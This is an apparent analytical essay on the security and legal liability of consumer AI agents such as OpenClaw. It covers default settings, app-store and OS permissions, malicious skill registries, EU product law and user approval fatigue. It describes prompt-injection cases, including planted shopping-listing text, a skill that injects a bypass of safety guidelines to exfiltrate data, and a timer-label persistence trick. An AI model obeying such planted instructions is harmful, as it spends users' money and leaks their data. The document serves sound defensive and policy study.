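OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026. According to Rudolph, the project cut or simplified many settings and moved the rest out of the initial setup so people could start a conversation sooner. This makes the defaults more important, since a new user may never look at the other settings.

TechSpot pointed out that OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default. The developers confirm this in their documentation and add that, with the default settings, commands run directly on the user's machine without asking the user first. A successful prompt injection can therefore reach anything the user's account can.

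The program also leaves the passwords and access keys in its shared secret store unencrypted on the disk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had criticized earlier versions for storing credentials this way and recommended using the operating system's keychain, which is built to protect passwords. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, found that the new version also keeps part of the conversation unencrypted in the browser's profile folder so that it can start faster.

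OpenClaw relies on file permissions to protect stored secrets. The permissions keep out other people's accounts on the same computer, but not necessarily the agent, because its commands normally run in the user's own account. In documentation from before the 2.0 release, OpenClaw's developers warned that an agent can read any unencrypted credential in a file it can access. They recommend encrypting the whole disk, which helps if someone steals the laptop but does little while the owner is logged in and the agent is running. For stronger protection, they suggest an outside password manager such as 1Password.

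The project says it leaves the sandbox off because OpenClaw is a personal assistant for "one trusted operator". That is a reasonable way to decide who may give the agent orders, but it is poor protection against prompt injection because the web pages and emails the agent reads may not be trustworthy.

Another reason to leave access open is that limits can make an agent less appealing. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that agents become more fun and interesting with more access, but also more dangerous. A sandbox that broke half of a new user's requests would probably not stay on for long.

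The project chose safer defaults elsewhere. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, and the 2.0 setup stops an installation that would expose the program to a network without a login. Users can now enter a password in a masked field that keeps it out of the chat and away from the model. The project also provides a command that checks the security settings, but users have to know to run it.

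A model provider can't fix the other defaults, because the sandbox setting and the unencrypted secrets are on the user's laptop. The provider does receive the text of the conversation, even in OpenClaw's incognito mode, and might guess from the tool calls that an agent has too much access. It could then warn the user, train the model to be more careful or refuse to serve the app.

The OpenClaw project has the opposite problem. It can change its defaults in the next release, but it can't retrain Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI control those models. It could in principle retrain a downloadable model like Kimi K2.5, but users could still choose another one. Their choice affects how often attacks succeed. In the older Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. OpenClaw 2.0 also accepts models that run entirely on the user's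 computer, where no provider screens the traffic.

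## What do operating systems and app stores check?

Even an agent whose model runs on the user's own computer needs an operating system. The platform vendor that controls the system can decide which programs people may install and what an installed program may access. Apple relies heavily on controlling installation on the iPhone, because in most countries people can get apps only from its store. Anyone can download a program onto a Mac or a Windows PC, so limits on what installed programs may access matter more there.

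### Letting programs in and taking them out

App stores start by reviewing apps. Apple says in its *App Review Guidelines* that experts look at every app and that it scans each one for malware. Developers must provide a working login and describe every new feature. Apple also holds them responsible for everything in their apps, including code from other companies.

Code signing ties a program to its developer. The developer gets a certificate from the vendor and signs the finished program with a secret key. The user's device checks the signature to see whether anyone has altered the program since. The signature shows who published the program, but not whether it is safe. For programs from outside the store, Apple offers notarization, a lighter check. In the EU and Japan, it also notarizes iPhone apps sold by other stores, applying only some of its guidelines.

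A vendor can also revoke a developer's certificate, after which devices refuse that developer's software. Certificates expire too, and Apple warns in the notices collected under *Siri AI is now open to all developers* that installer packages signed with one old type of certificate will stop installing on February 1, 2027. Google can remotely disable or delete harmful apps on Android phones through Play Protect, its built-in scanner, and can switch off malicious extensions in people's Chrome browsers.

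These tools work well against malicious programs. But in the case of the $900 headset, the harmful part was a line of invisible text in a shopping listing, and none of the programs was malicious. Withdrawing OpenClaw in response would have disabled the agent for every user.

### What the store rules cover

Apple's guideline 2.5.2 requires iPhone apps to be self-contained and bars them from downloading or running code that adds or changes features. The rule also applies to notarized iPhone apps from other stores, and Apple did not list it among the changes in its October 2026 revision. Apps in the Mac App Store must run in a sandbox and may not ask for administrator rights. OpenClaw would fail the sandbox requirement with its default settings. Google's *Device and Network Abuse* similarly bars Android apps from updating themselves outside the Play Store.

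Such rules are meant to keep the program on the user's phone the same as the one the reviewer saw, which is a sensible goal for most software. But an agent can behave differently even if its code stays the same, because it may read a page that didn't exist when the reviewer tested it. The text on that page isn't code under rule 2.5.2, and an agent that follows instructions in it hasn't installed anything. The app maker can also switch to another model on a remote server without changing the app.

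In October 2026, Apple added guideline 2.5.19, which spells out an older ban on misrepresenting an app during review and then changing it after approval. The guideline targets developers who hide features on purpose. It probably doesn't apply to an honest developer whose agent follows a planted instruction, because that developer hasn't misrepresented anything.

Reviewers could test an agent by planting instructions in the pages it reads, as Anthropic and Gray Swan do. That would catch the weakest agents. But the test would measure how often an agent fails, so Apple would have to decide what failure rate is acceptable for an app that can spend money.

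Apple's Guideline 5.1.2(i) also requires apps to disclose clearly when they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first, according to 9to5Mac's summary of the change. Apple may remove apps that share user data without consent (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*).

Apple enforces this rule. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains of repeated rejections under it. The reviewers faulted the app because it didn't explain what data it sent to an AI service, name the recipient or ask the user's permission. Under the rule, an agent's user learns which model provider will read their mail, but the rule doesn't limit what the agent does with the mail afterwards.

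### How much gets past review

Apple reports that in the past year it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and terminated over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These figures cover only the apps and accounts Apple caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of AI "nudify" apps in the App Store that Apple's checks had missed, although Apple had long prohibited such apps. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in April the group found the store's search suggestions and advertisements steering people to them. A hidden weakness in an agent would presumably be harder to spot than a nudify app, which a person can recognize fairly easily once it is running.

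The best evidence on how often unwanted apps get through comes from Android. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2021), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, used records from a security company's software on about 12 million devices over four months in 2019. They counted an app as unwanted if several antivirus programs flagged it. About 0.6% of the apps installed from Google Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other Android stores, so Google's checks seem to help a good deal. But because people get most of their apps from Google Play, it still accounted for about two-thirds of all unwanted installations.

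Browser extensions are closer to agents, since many can read and change the pages a person visits. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) tracked Google's extension store from July 2020 to February 2023. The extensions that Google later removed for containing malware had about 280 million users in total and had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days. These figures exclude any malware that Google never found. Google responded that less than 1% of installations from the store in 2024 included malware. Both claims can be true, since a small share of a huge number of installations can still affect many people.

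All of this evidence predates today's consumer agents or concerns other kinds of software. It suggests that review filters out most bad programs but that a determined developer can still get one through. It can't show how well review would handle a legitimate agent that strangers manipulate later.

App stores don't review agents that people install from elsewhere. People install OpenClaw by typing commands, and the skills they add come from registries that Apple, Google and Microsoft don't run. For these users, the vendor has only its second power.

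### Permissions on the Mac

Since version 10.15, macOS has required the user's consent before apps can open certain files, as Apple describes in *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The Full Disk Access permission lets an app bypass most of these controls. It exists mainly so that backup programs can copy everything.

In autumn 2026, Apple complained that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. Apple said it was acting now because the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous.

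The changes arrived in November in a test version, macOS 27.3 beta 2. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what the user now has to do:

1. Find the app on the disk and add it to the list by hand.
2. Turn down the default button, "Choose Folders", and click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
3. Click a separate red button for each type of data the app could reach.
4. Turn on the access, enter a password and confirm again.

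An agent that only has to sort receipts is much safer if the user chooses which folders it can open. A planted instruction to search the laptop for tax returns would then fail even if the model tried to follow it. Apple also split the permission to control other apps into two settings, which users can limit to particular apps. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a new indicator shows when one app uses system-level control over another. Some early testers want to hide it because it appears for window managers they approved long ago.

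Tsai, who develops Mac software, points out that apps can't tell the system which folders they need or find out which ones the user has granted. The developer has to explain this in a manual or an extra window, and if users aren't sure what to choose, Apple tells them to ask the developer. There is also no read-only option, so an agent that only needs to look at photos also gets permission to delete them. The new rules apply only to new requests, so an agent that had full access before the update keeps it.

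### Separate accounts on Windows

Microsoft treats the agent as a separate user of the same computer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced this approach for Copilot Actions, a feature that lets Microsoft's assistant carry out tasks on a PC. The agent gets its own standard account, which has no administrator rights, and works in a contained "agent workspace". Windows can then apply separate limits to the agent and to the person.

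If the agent had its own account, file permissions like those on OpenClaw's stored passwords would block its access to the protected files. It could still misuse any credentials it needed for its work.

The workspace runs in a separate Windows session. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes this as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations while still isolating the agent. The feature is off by default. According to *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, only an administrator can turn it on, but that turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. A parent who turns it on for a family PC also turns it on for the children's accounts. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reports Microsoft's warning that agents could leak data or install malware without proper controls.

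In October 2026, Microsoft released a more general tool, Microsoft Execution Containers, which it had previewed in June. Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, reports that the containers can limit an agent's access to files, applications and the network. The announcement, reposted as *Microsoft Execution Containers*, presents them as an alternative to giving agents unrestricted access. How much they help consumers will depend on whether app makers use them by default, since few consumers will write security policies for their laptops.

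### Google's ban on autonomous control

Android has an accessibility interface that lets one app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. It exists for people who have difficulty seeing or touching a screen. An agent needs the same abilities to operate a shopping app that doesn't offer a direct connection for agents.

Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* forbids apps from using the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Apps may still use it to run fixed rules written by a person, such as "when I get home, turn on Wi-Fi". Tools whose main purpose is to help people with disabilities are exempt, but Google says general assistants don't qualify, even if they help some disabled users.

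The wording took effect on January 28, 2026. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) argues that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. The concern is serious because criminals have used this interface for years to operate banking apps on infected phones.

Of these rules, Google's is the closest to a complete answer to prompt injection on a phone, because injected instructions can't make an agent press the wrong button if it can't press buttons at all. It is also the bluntest rule, since it applies regardless of how careful the agent is or whether its owner wants the help. As a Google Play policy, it doesn't cover agents that phone makers build into the system.

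### Confirmations inside Siri

Apple lets agents act inside other apps if they go through its own assistant. An app maker describes an action, such as deleting a photo or placing an order, to the system, and Siri can then call it. In *Secure your app*, a 2026 session for developers, two Apple engineers explain how the company tries to make this safe. They call indirect prompt injection an active research area and recommend deterministic protections as the baseline.

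Before Siri runs an action, a separate part of the system estimates the risk from the current state of the device and what is known about the action in advance, such as whether it destroys data. If the risk is high, the action runs only if the user confirms it.

The engineers use a timer to show why both kinds of information matter. A timer can have a label, which the model writes, so a planted instruction could get the model to store further instructions there. When the user later asks Siri to list the timers, the label enters a fresh conversation and the attack continues. A fixed list of dangerous actions would probably have left timers out, because setting one seems harmless.

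Siri also works from the lock screen, so sensitive actions can require the user to unlock the phone first. For Apple's standard types of action, developers can make this requirement stricter, but their app won't build if they try to weaken it.

Apple's tools let app makers who build their own agents add a check that runs before every tool call, but the app makers have to write the check themselves. In the session's example, an agent tries to order tea, and the check stops the order unless the user agrees. The headset purchase had no such confirmation step.

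None of this covers an agent like OpenClaw that clicks through a website in a browser. For payments, the vendor's better option is to require the user's approval whenever a saved card is used. Apple Pay already shows the amount and requires a face, a fingerprint or a passcode for a purchase. An agent can fill in a form but can't supply a fingerprint. If the browser treated every saved card this way, the user would have seen the $900 charge before the money left, though each legitimate purchase would involve one more interruption.

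### The children's purchases

Platforms have faced legal action over unwanted charges before. Around 2011, children playing free games on their parents' phones and tablets were buying virtual goods, sometimes spending hundreds of dollars. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought cases against all three large app stores, arguing that it was unfair to bill account holders without their informed consent.

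| Company | What the FTC objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Entering a password once opened a 15-minute window for further purchases, which Apple didn't explain | Settled in 2014, with refunds of at least $32.5 million |
| Google | A similar window of 30 minutes | Settled in 2014, with refunds of at least $19 million |
| Amazon | At first, no password for in-app purchases at all | A court found Amazon liable in 2016; more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds |

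The FTC went after the stores because they ran the payment screen and could fix it for everyone, even though the stores hadn't made the games and children had pressed the buttons. US law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. One FTC commissioner, Joshua Wright, dissented in the Apple case, arguing that the window was convenient for most customers and that only a tiny fraction had complained.

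A user who approves one purchase and unknowingly lets the agent make any others for the rest of the session is much like a parent who typed a password in 2012. If Siri placed orders this way through Apple's own payment system, the cases would be a strong argument against Apple.

The comparison is much weaker for the $900 headset. In the children's cases, Apple, Google and Amazon handled the billing and kept a share of each sale, so they could return the money. The import deposit went from the user's bank to a fraudster, and the browser's maker earned nothing from it. The user had also asked the agent to shop, whereas nobody had asked the children to buy anything. The children's cases also involved a badly explained screen rather than an attacker.

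Apple's new warnings could matter here too, because a user who has clicked through several red buttons will have a harder time arguing that the harm was impossible to avoid. That is a good reason to judge a platform by whether its safe option works, and not only by how strongly it warns people against the other one. Two of the three cases ended in settlements, which don't bind courts in later disputes.

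### Whose agent gets in?

A platform vendor that limits other companies' agents often has one of its own. Apple was building Siri AI into Files, Mail, Messages and Safari while it was tightening Full Disk Access. A rival that wants to work across the same data has to ask users to bypass the system's protections. Google bars other assistants from controlling apps through the accessibility interface, while its own Gemini has begun to carry out tasks inside some Android apps.

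The vendors argue that they can test and limit their own agents in ways they can't with other developers' agents. This defense has some merit, since Siri AI goes through Apple's risk checks and an agent with Full Disk Access doesn't. The Mac changes also look less hostile to rivals than some developers had feared. Tsai quotes the blogger John Gruber, who thinks the changes give users more control. Rivals can reply that Apple chose which route got the risk checks and could open that route to their agents.

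The dispute isn't always between an operating system and an app, as the Doubao phone shows. In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of an assistant built into a phone made by ZTE. The assistant had a system-level permission that ordinary apps can't get, which let it read the screen and simulate touches in other companies' apps. For example, it could compare prices across shops and then place an order.

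Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out. Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay also resisted the assistant. Tencent said it had done nothing special and that the assistant might have triggered its existing security measures. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat, then restricted its use in banking and payment apps and some games.

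Here the phone's makers had given the agent access, and the host services took it away. An app that handles money has good reason to block software that simulates a person's taps, since fraudsters use such software too. But Tencent and Alibaba also have a commercial reason to block agents, because they build AI assistants of their own and a shop loses advertising income when an agent skips the pages with ads. An outsider sees the same login error whatever the motive. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent raises similar questions in the US.

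The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give rivals free access to the same operating system features that their own services use. Platforms may restrict that access for security only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for Google, including which Android features rival AI services should get.

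Apple's dispute with the EU was still unresolved in autumn 2026. Siri AI was unavailable in the EU on the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, and Apple said only that it was working with the EU to find a path forward. Apple did not list the Mac among the exclusions, which fits the law's scope, because the EU has designated the iPhone and iPad systems under the Act but not macOS. EU users of the excluded devices therefore lack a feature that has unusually careful confirmations, although Apple could presumably change that by giving rivals comparable access.

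*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models the underlying problem for online accounts. If the platform may refuse any agent, it can protect its systems, but it can also block a rival's agent after the rival has paid to adapt it. Rivals expect this and invest too little. If users may bring any agent, that threat disappears, but the agent's maker has too little reason to prevent harm to other people.

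Under one proposed middle course, platforms could not arbitrarily refuse an agent that meets verifiable standards, such as clear authorization by the user, a record of its actions and a way to revoke its access. They could still block other agents. This does better than either extreme in the proposal's simulations, but those use numbers chosen to illustrate the model, not to measure a real market.

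The same idea could work for operating systems. Apple could let any certified agent use the same route as Siri, with the same confirmations. Certification would be hard, though. A tester can verify that an agent keeps a log and that the user can shut it off, but resistance to prompt injection is a failure rate that changes with each new model and attack. Someone would have to set the acceptable rate and keep testing, and if the operating system vendor did it, rivals would again depend on that vendor for access.

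## Who answers for third-party skills and connectors?

An agent that passes a certification test can behave differently once its user installs an add-on that nobody tested. Most add-ons are skills or connectors. A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. A connector is a server that gives the agent tools, such as "add a calendar entry", usually through MCP.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill's scripts run on the user's computer with the user's full privileges. A connector's code often runs on a server that someone else administers. A remote connector can't open files on the user's computer by itself, but it receives whatever the agent sends it, and its replies go into the model's prompt like any other text. Its operator can also change it at any time without the user installing anything.

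An installed skill has the same access as the agent. According to Unit 42, nothing separates the skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through the accounts the agent is logged in to. The damage it can do therefore depends on how the agent is set up, and OpenClaw's default settings are close to the worst case.

Most skills have a use for that access. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of 64,324 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and found signs of typed system commands in 58% and of network access in 57%. Their search doesn't show whether a skill misuses either one.

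### Why plain language gets past scanners

Traditional malware scanners compare files with known malware and look for suspicious operations in code, but a skill can do harm with one sentence of instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarizing spreadsheets whose last step is to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The attacker doesn't need to include a script because the agent can already upload files. The attacker can also reword the sentence endlessly, and the same sentence would be fine in a skill that openly offers to validate files online.

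Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 1,477 skills, 886 of them malicious. Using only fixed rules, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills in one of their collections, where the attacks are written in ordinary language, and NVIDIA's caught 11.8%. When a language model also read the skills, the rates rose to 96.8% and 64.5%.

Attackers can also split an attack between a skill's instructions and its code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill that requires the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script sends the presentation to a stranger's server. Each part looks harmless on its own, because regular backups are good practice and the script resembles an ordinary upload.

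Other skills download part of their content when they run, so their authors can change that content after the skill has been scanned. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Snyk found unverifiable outside dependencies of this general kind in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*). For example, the skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, regularly fetched new instructions from the site. The researchers warned that Moltbook's operator could use the skill to hijack the agents of 1.5 million users.

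### Cisco's test

In January 2026 three Cisco researchers, Chang, Narajala and Habler, ran a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" in OpenClaw. Its instructions had the agent run a command that sent data, without the user's knowledge, to a server the skill's author controlled. They also contained a prompt injection to make the agent bypass its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. Cisco's scanner reported nine problems with the skill, two of them critical.

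Someone had also inflated the skill's ranking to number one in the registry, so users who tried to be careful by choosing a popular skill would have been more likely to install it.

A single skill can show that the attack works but not how common such skills are. Cisco also launched its scanner in the same post, so it had a reason to pick a dramatic example. But others found the same weakness. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organization, describes a January 26 demonstration in which security researchers shared a poisoned OpenClaw skill on the registry. Its hidden prompt let them run any code on a user's system.

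The Cisco post repeats an often-cited figure, that 26% of 31,000 skills contained a vulnerability. The figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied skills from two other registries. Its definition of a vulnerability includes deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that could make harm possible. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that the paper classed as strongly suggesting malicious intent.

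### What the audits found

Audits that confirm malicious skills one by one report much lower rates. The exception is *ClawHavoc* (2026), in which a researcher at the security company Koi audited all of ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries, the most of any of these audits.

| Audit | Registry and date | Skills | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%), after sandbox tests and manual review |
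| Koi | ClawHub, around the start of February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 (12%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub and the top 100 on skills.sh, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%), after partial manual review |
| Koi | ClawHub, mid-February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, published March 2026 | 150,108 | 400 (0.27%), after manual review |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 (0.95%), after sandbox tests and manual review |

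The Koi and Snyk audits examined largely the same registry within days of each other, but Koi found 341 malicious skills and Snyk found 76. Much of the gap is probably due to method. The Snyk researchers didn't have time to review everything their software had flagged, so their 76 is a minimum.

They also found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of skills and some kind of issue in 36.8%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, gives the 36.8% figure as the "malicious-skill rate", which appears to be a misreading.

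Scanners produce even higher numbers. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report that ClawHub's own labels marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious in March. They suspected that most such alarms were false, so they took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill from another source and compared each skill with the software project around it. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The true share could be higher, because an attacker can build a convincing project around a bad skill, and the sample didn't include ClawHub's skills. Even so, a scanner's warning is weak evidence of malice.

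Yang and colleagues found that the most common cause of false alarms was access to passwords, keys or local files that a skill legitimately needed. For example, a scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls because the skill sent an access key to the company that issued it.

The number of malicious skills also overstates the number of attackers. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and SC Media reports that 335 of Koi's first 341 seemed to belong to one campaign. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from the wild, 86% of which told the user or agent to install a supposedly required program that was actually malware. When Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates, 193 skills remained.

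There is much less evidence about connectors. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and "tool poisoning" (malicious instructions in a tool's description) in 5.5%. Neither figure is the share of connectors confirmed to be malicious, which would be hard to measure because an auditor often can't see the code on someone else's server.

### Did the registries improve?

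At first, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). After the February attacks, OpenClaw began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many antivirus engines, and rescanning them daily, though it admitted that this was "not a silver bullet".

By May, users could report skills, and OpenClaw could ban the accounts that published them. The registry's rules now prohibit disguised installation commands, undeclared requests for secret keys and manipulated rankings. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes audit labels ranging from "Pass" to "Malicious", but the registry remains "open to publishing". Two of the other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, still had no scanner when Yang and colleagues surveyed them for their November paper.

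The best evidence of improvement is a follow-up by Zhao and colleagues. On July 15, they could still identify only 23 of the 627 malicious skills in their study on ClawHub, and all 23 carried a warning label. Removal was apparently slow, though. The Snyk researchers publicly named an account called zaycv on February 5, but the April 20 snapshot still contained 20 malicious skills from it.

It is less clear that ClawHub has become better at stopping new attacks. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the malicious skills found in the wild but only 21.6% of the full collection, most of which researchers had generated for testing. VirusTotal therefore seems much better at recognizing known campaigns than unfamiliar ones. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's own rule-based scanner caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills, though it never blocked a harmless one.

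In June, ClawHub's three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. Xiong and Zhang had two people review a sample, and the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a warning. The sample came from 276 skills whose files the researchers could verify, so the figure may not hold for the whole registry. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three registries that claimed to have security checks.

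The share of malicious skills on ClawHub fell from 12% in Koi's first audit to about 1% in April. This drop is weak evidence about how well screening works, because the registry grew more than twentyfold between the two audits and they used different methods.

### Nobody's skill

The shopping skill in the $900 headset purchase would probably have passed all of these checks, because the scanners look mainly for malicious skills and this one was only carelessly written. The user who lost the money can turn to several parties, but each has a ready reason to deny responsibility.

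A skill or connector's author may be impossible to find. ClawHub shows an owner for 99.8% of its listings, but an owner is only an account, and no registry ties accounts to a verified identity. Open-source licenses also disclaim responsibility. The MIT License, which OpenClaw uses, provides software "as is", without warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability for claims arising from it. Whether a court would enforce these terms against a consumer depends on the country and the type of claim.

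OpenClaw presents ClawHub, its skill registry, as a host. It tells people to report a flaw in a skill to the skill's publisher, because the registry "does not maintain or patch third-party skill or plugin code".

App makers tend to treat add-ons as the user's choice. *Agent Skills in the Wild* quotes Anthropic's advice to "install only from trusted sources" and to "thoroughly audit untrusted skills". A programmer can follow this advice, but most consumers can't audit a script, and a skill's popularity is easy to fake.

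CoSAI's framework leaves out both registries and add-on authors, but it gives the makers of agent frameworks primary responsibility for safety controls when an agent uses tools. On that view, OpenClaw should limit what a skill can do regardless of who wrote it. This seems right, especially since the OpenClaw project runs both the agent and the registry. But a user in Europe would have to rely on EU law to get any money back.

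### Open source in EU law

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, makes a similar distinction. Most of its duties start in December 2027.

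**A volunteer author** who publishes a free, open-source skill as a hobby is generally outside both laws. Authors lose this exemption if they charge for the skill. Under the Directive, they also lose it if they supply the skill in exchange for personal data, unless they use the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A shop that publishes a free skill to bring in orders is probably engaged in a commercial activity too. Criminals are still liable under other laws, if anyone can identify them.

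The Cyber Resilience Act has a category, the "open-source software steward", for organizations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation probably fits this description, since companies such as Tencent have built services on OpenClaw. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents, but it can't be fined under the Act. The Product Liability Directive also generally exempts non-profits that supply open-source software non-commercially.

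The foundation's duties as a steward would cover OpenClaw itself but probably not each skill on ClawHub. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, which explain how to read it, say that merely hosting open-source software on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. So the registry's description of itself as a host largely holds under the law, at least while the registry is not a business.

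A company that sells a hosted agent with a volunteer's skill built in can be liable under the Directive for defects in that skill, although the volunteer is not. If the company supplies an app covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, it must also exercise due diligence when choosing outside components, including free ones.

The claim against the manufacturer is weaker when the customer adds the skill later. The Directive makes a manufacturer answerable for components that it authorizes or consents to, but its recitals say that simply making it technically possible to add a component is not consent. A company that preinstalls the shopping skill would therefore be much more exposed to liability than one that merely lets the user download it from ClawHub, even though the customer could lose the same $900 either way.

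It is also uncertain whether a skill without any code is a product, and courts will have to decide. The Directive covers software but not information, such as the contents of an e-book. A page of English instructions looks like information, but it works like software because an agent carries it out.

### Sparing volunteers, and making registries answer

The argument for sparing volunteer authors from liability is strong. They earn nothing from their skills and can't control which agent runs them or what permissions it has. If one careless sentence could cost an author thousands of dollars, many would stop publishing, and the remaining skills would come mostly from companies with lawyers. Suing a hobbyist would also rarely get the user's money back. But without liability, these authors have little legal reason to be careful, so someone else has to check their work.

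Registries are in a good position to do this because they can stop a bad skill before thousands of people install it. Their job is also easier because a few accounts publish many of the malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills in the February campaign, 677 of them from a single account. Identity checks for publishers and a limit on uploads from new accounts would have made that campaign much harder to carry out.

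Scanning is cheap too. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Cisco's scanner cost about three cents per skill with the most expensive model they tried. At that price, scanning the 85,130 skills they collected from ClawHub would cost around $2,600.

Human review is harder to pay for. The most accurate scanner in those tests missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. On a registry like the one Zhao and colleagues studied, it would catch about 583 of the 627 malicious skills but also flag more than 4,000 harmless ones. A registry liable for every bad skill would probably block all or nearly all flagged skills. People could still get skills directly from GitHub, a code-sharing site where Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved more than 136,000.

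A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. Registries could be required to verify publishers, scan each new version, act on credible reports within a few days and warn everyone who had installed a skill that turned out to be malicious. They would be liable for failing to do these things, but not for every malicious skill that got through. The warnings matter because deleting a listing doesn't delete the copies on people's laptops. A small non-profit registry might need help paying for this, perhaps from the companies that sell agents and benefit from the skills.

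## How much can users be expected to do?

Users have to check whatever registries, app makers and platform vendors don't. They have to choose the agent, decide what it may access, approve its actions, vet its add-ons, watch its logs and revoke its credentials when something goes wrong. The companies that offer agents also hold users responsible for the results.

### What the terms assign to the user

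OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users of its agents responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and monitor their accounts for wrong payments. OpenAI says it hasn't verified third-party apps and tells users to add one only if they trust it and have read its terms and privacy policy.

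Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* makes the user responsible for what the agent does, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". Subscribers to the AI Ultra plan can request up to 200 multi-step tasks a day, far more than anyone could supervise closely.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn against relying on them without independent confirmation. The company limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 of a $900 loss from Anthropic. A person who connects Claude to OpenClaw with an access key comes under the company's commercial terms instead.

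These three companies are not unusual. Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept duties such as loyalty and care toward users, compared the terms of four consumer AI products. It classified all four as "implicit risk allocation" and found that paying for a subscription made no material difference.

### Do people read what they approve?

People tend to stop noticing warnings they see often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites older research on security warnings that found this, and studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the same problem with agents "approval fatigue".

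Most of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well users spot dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

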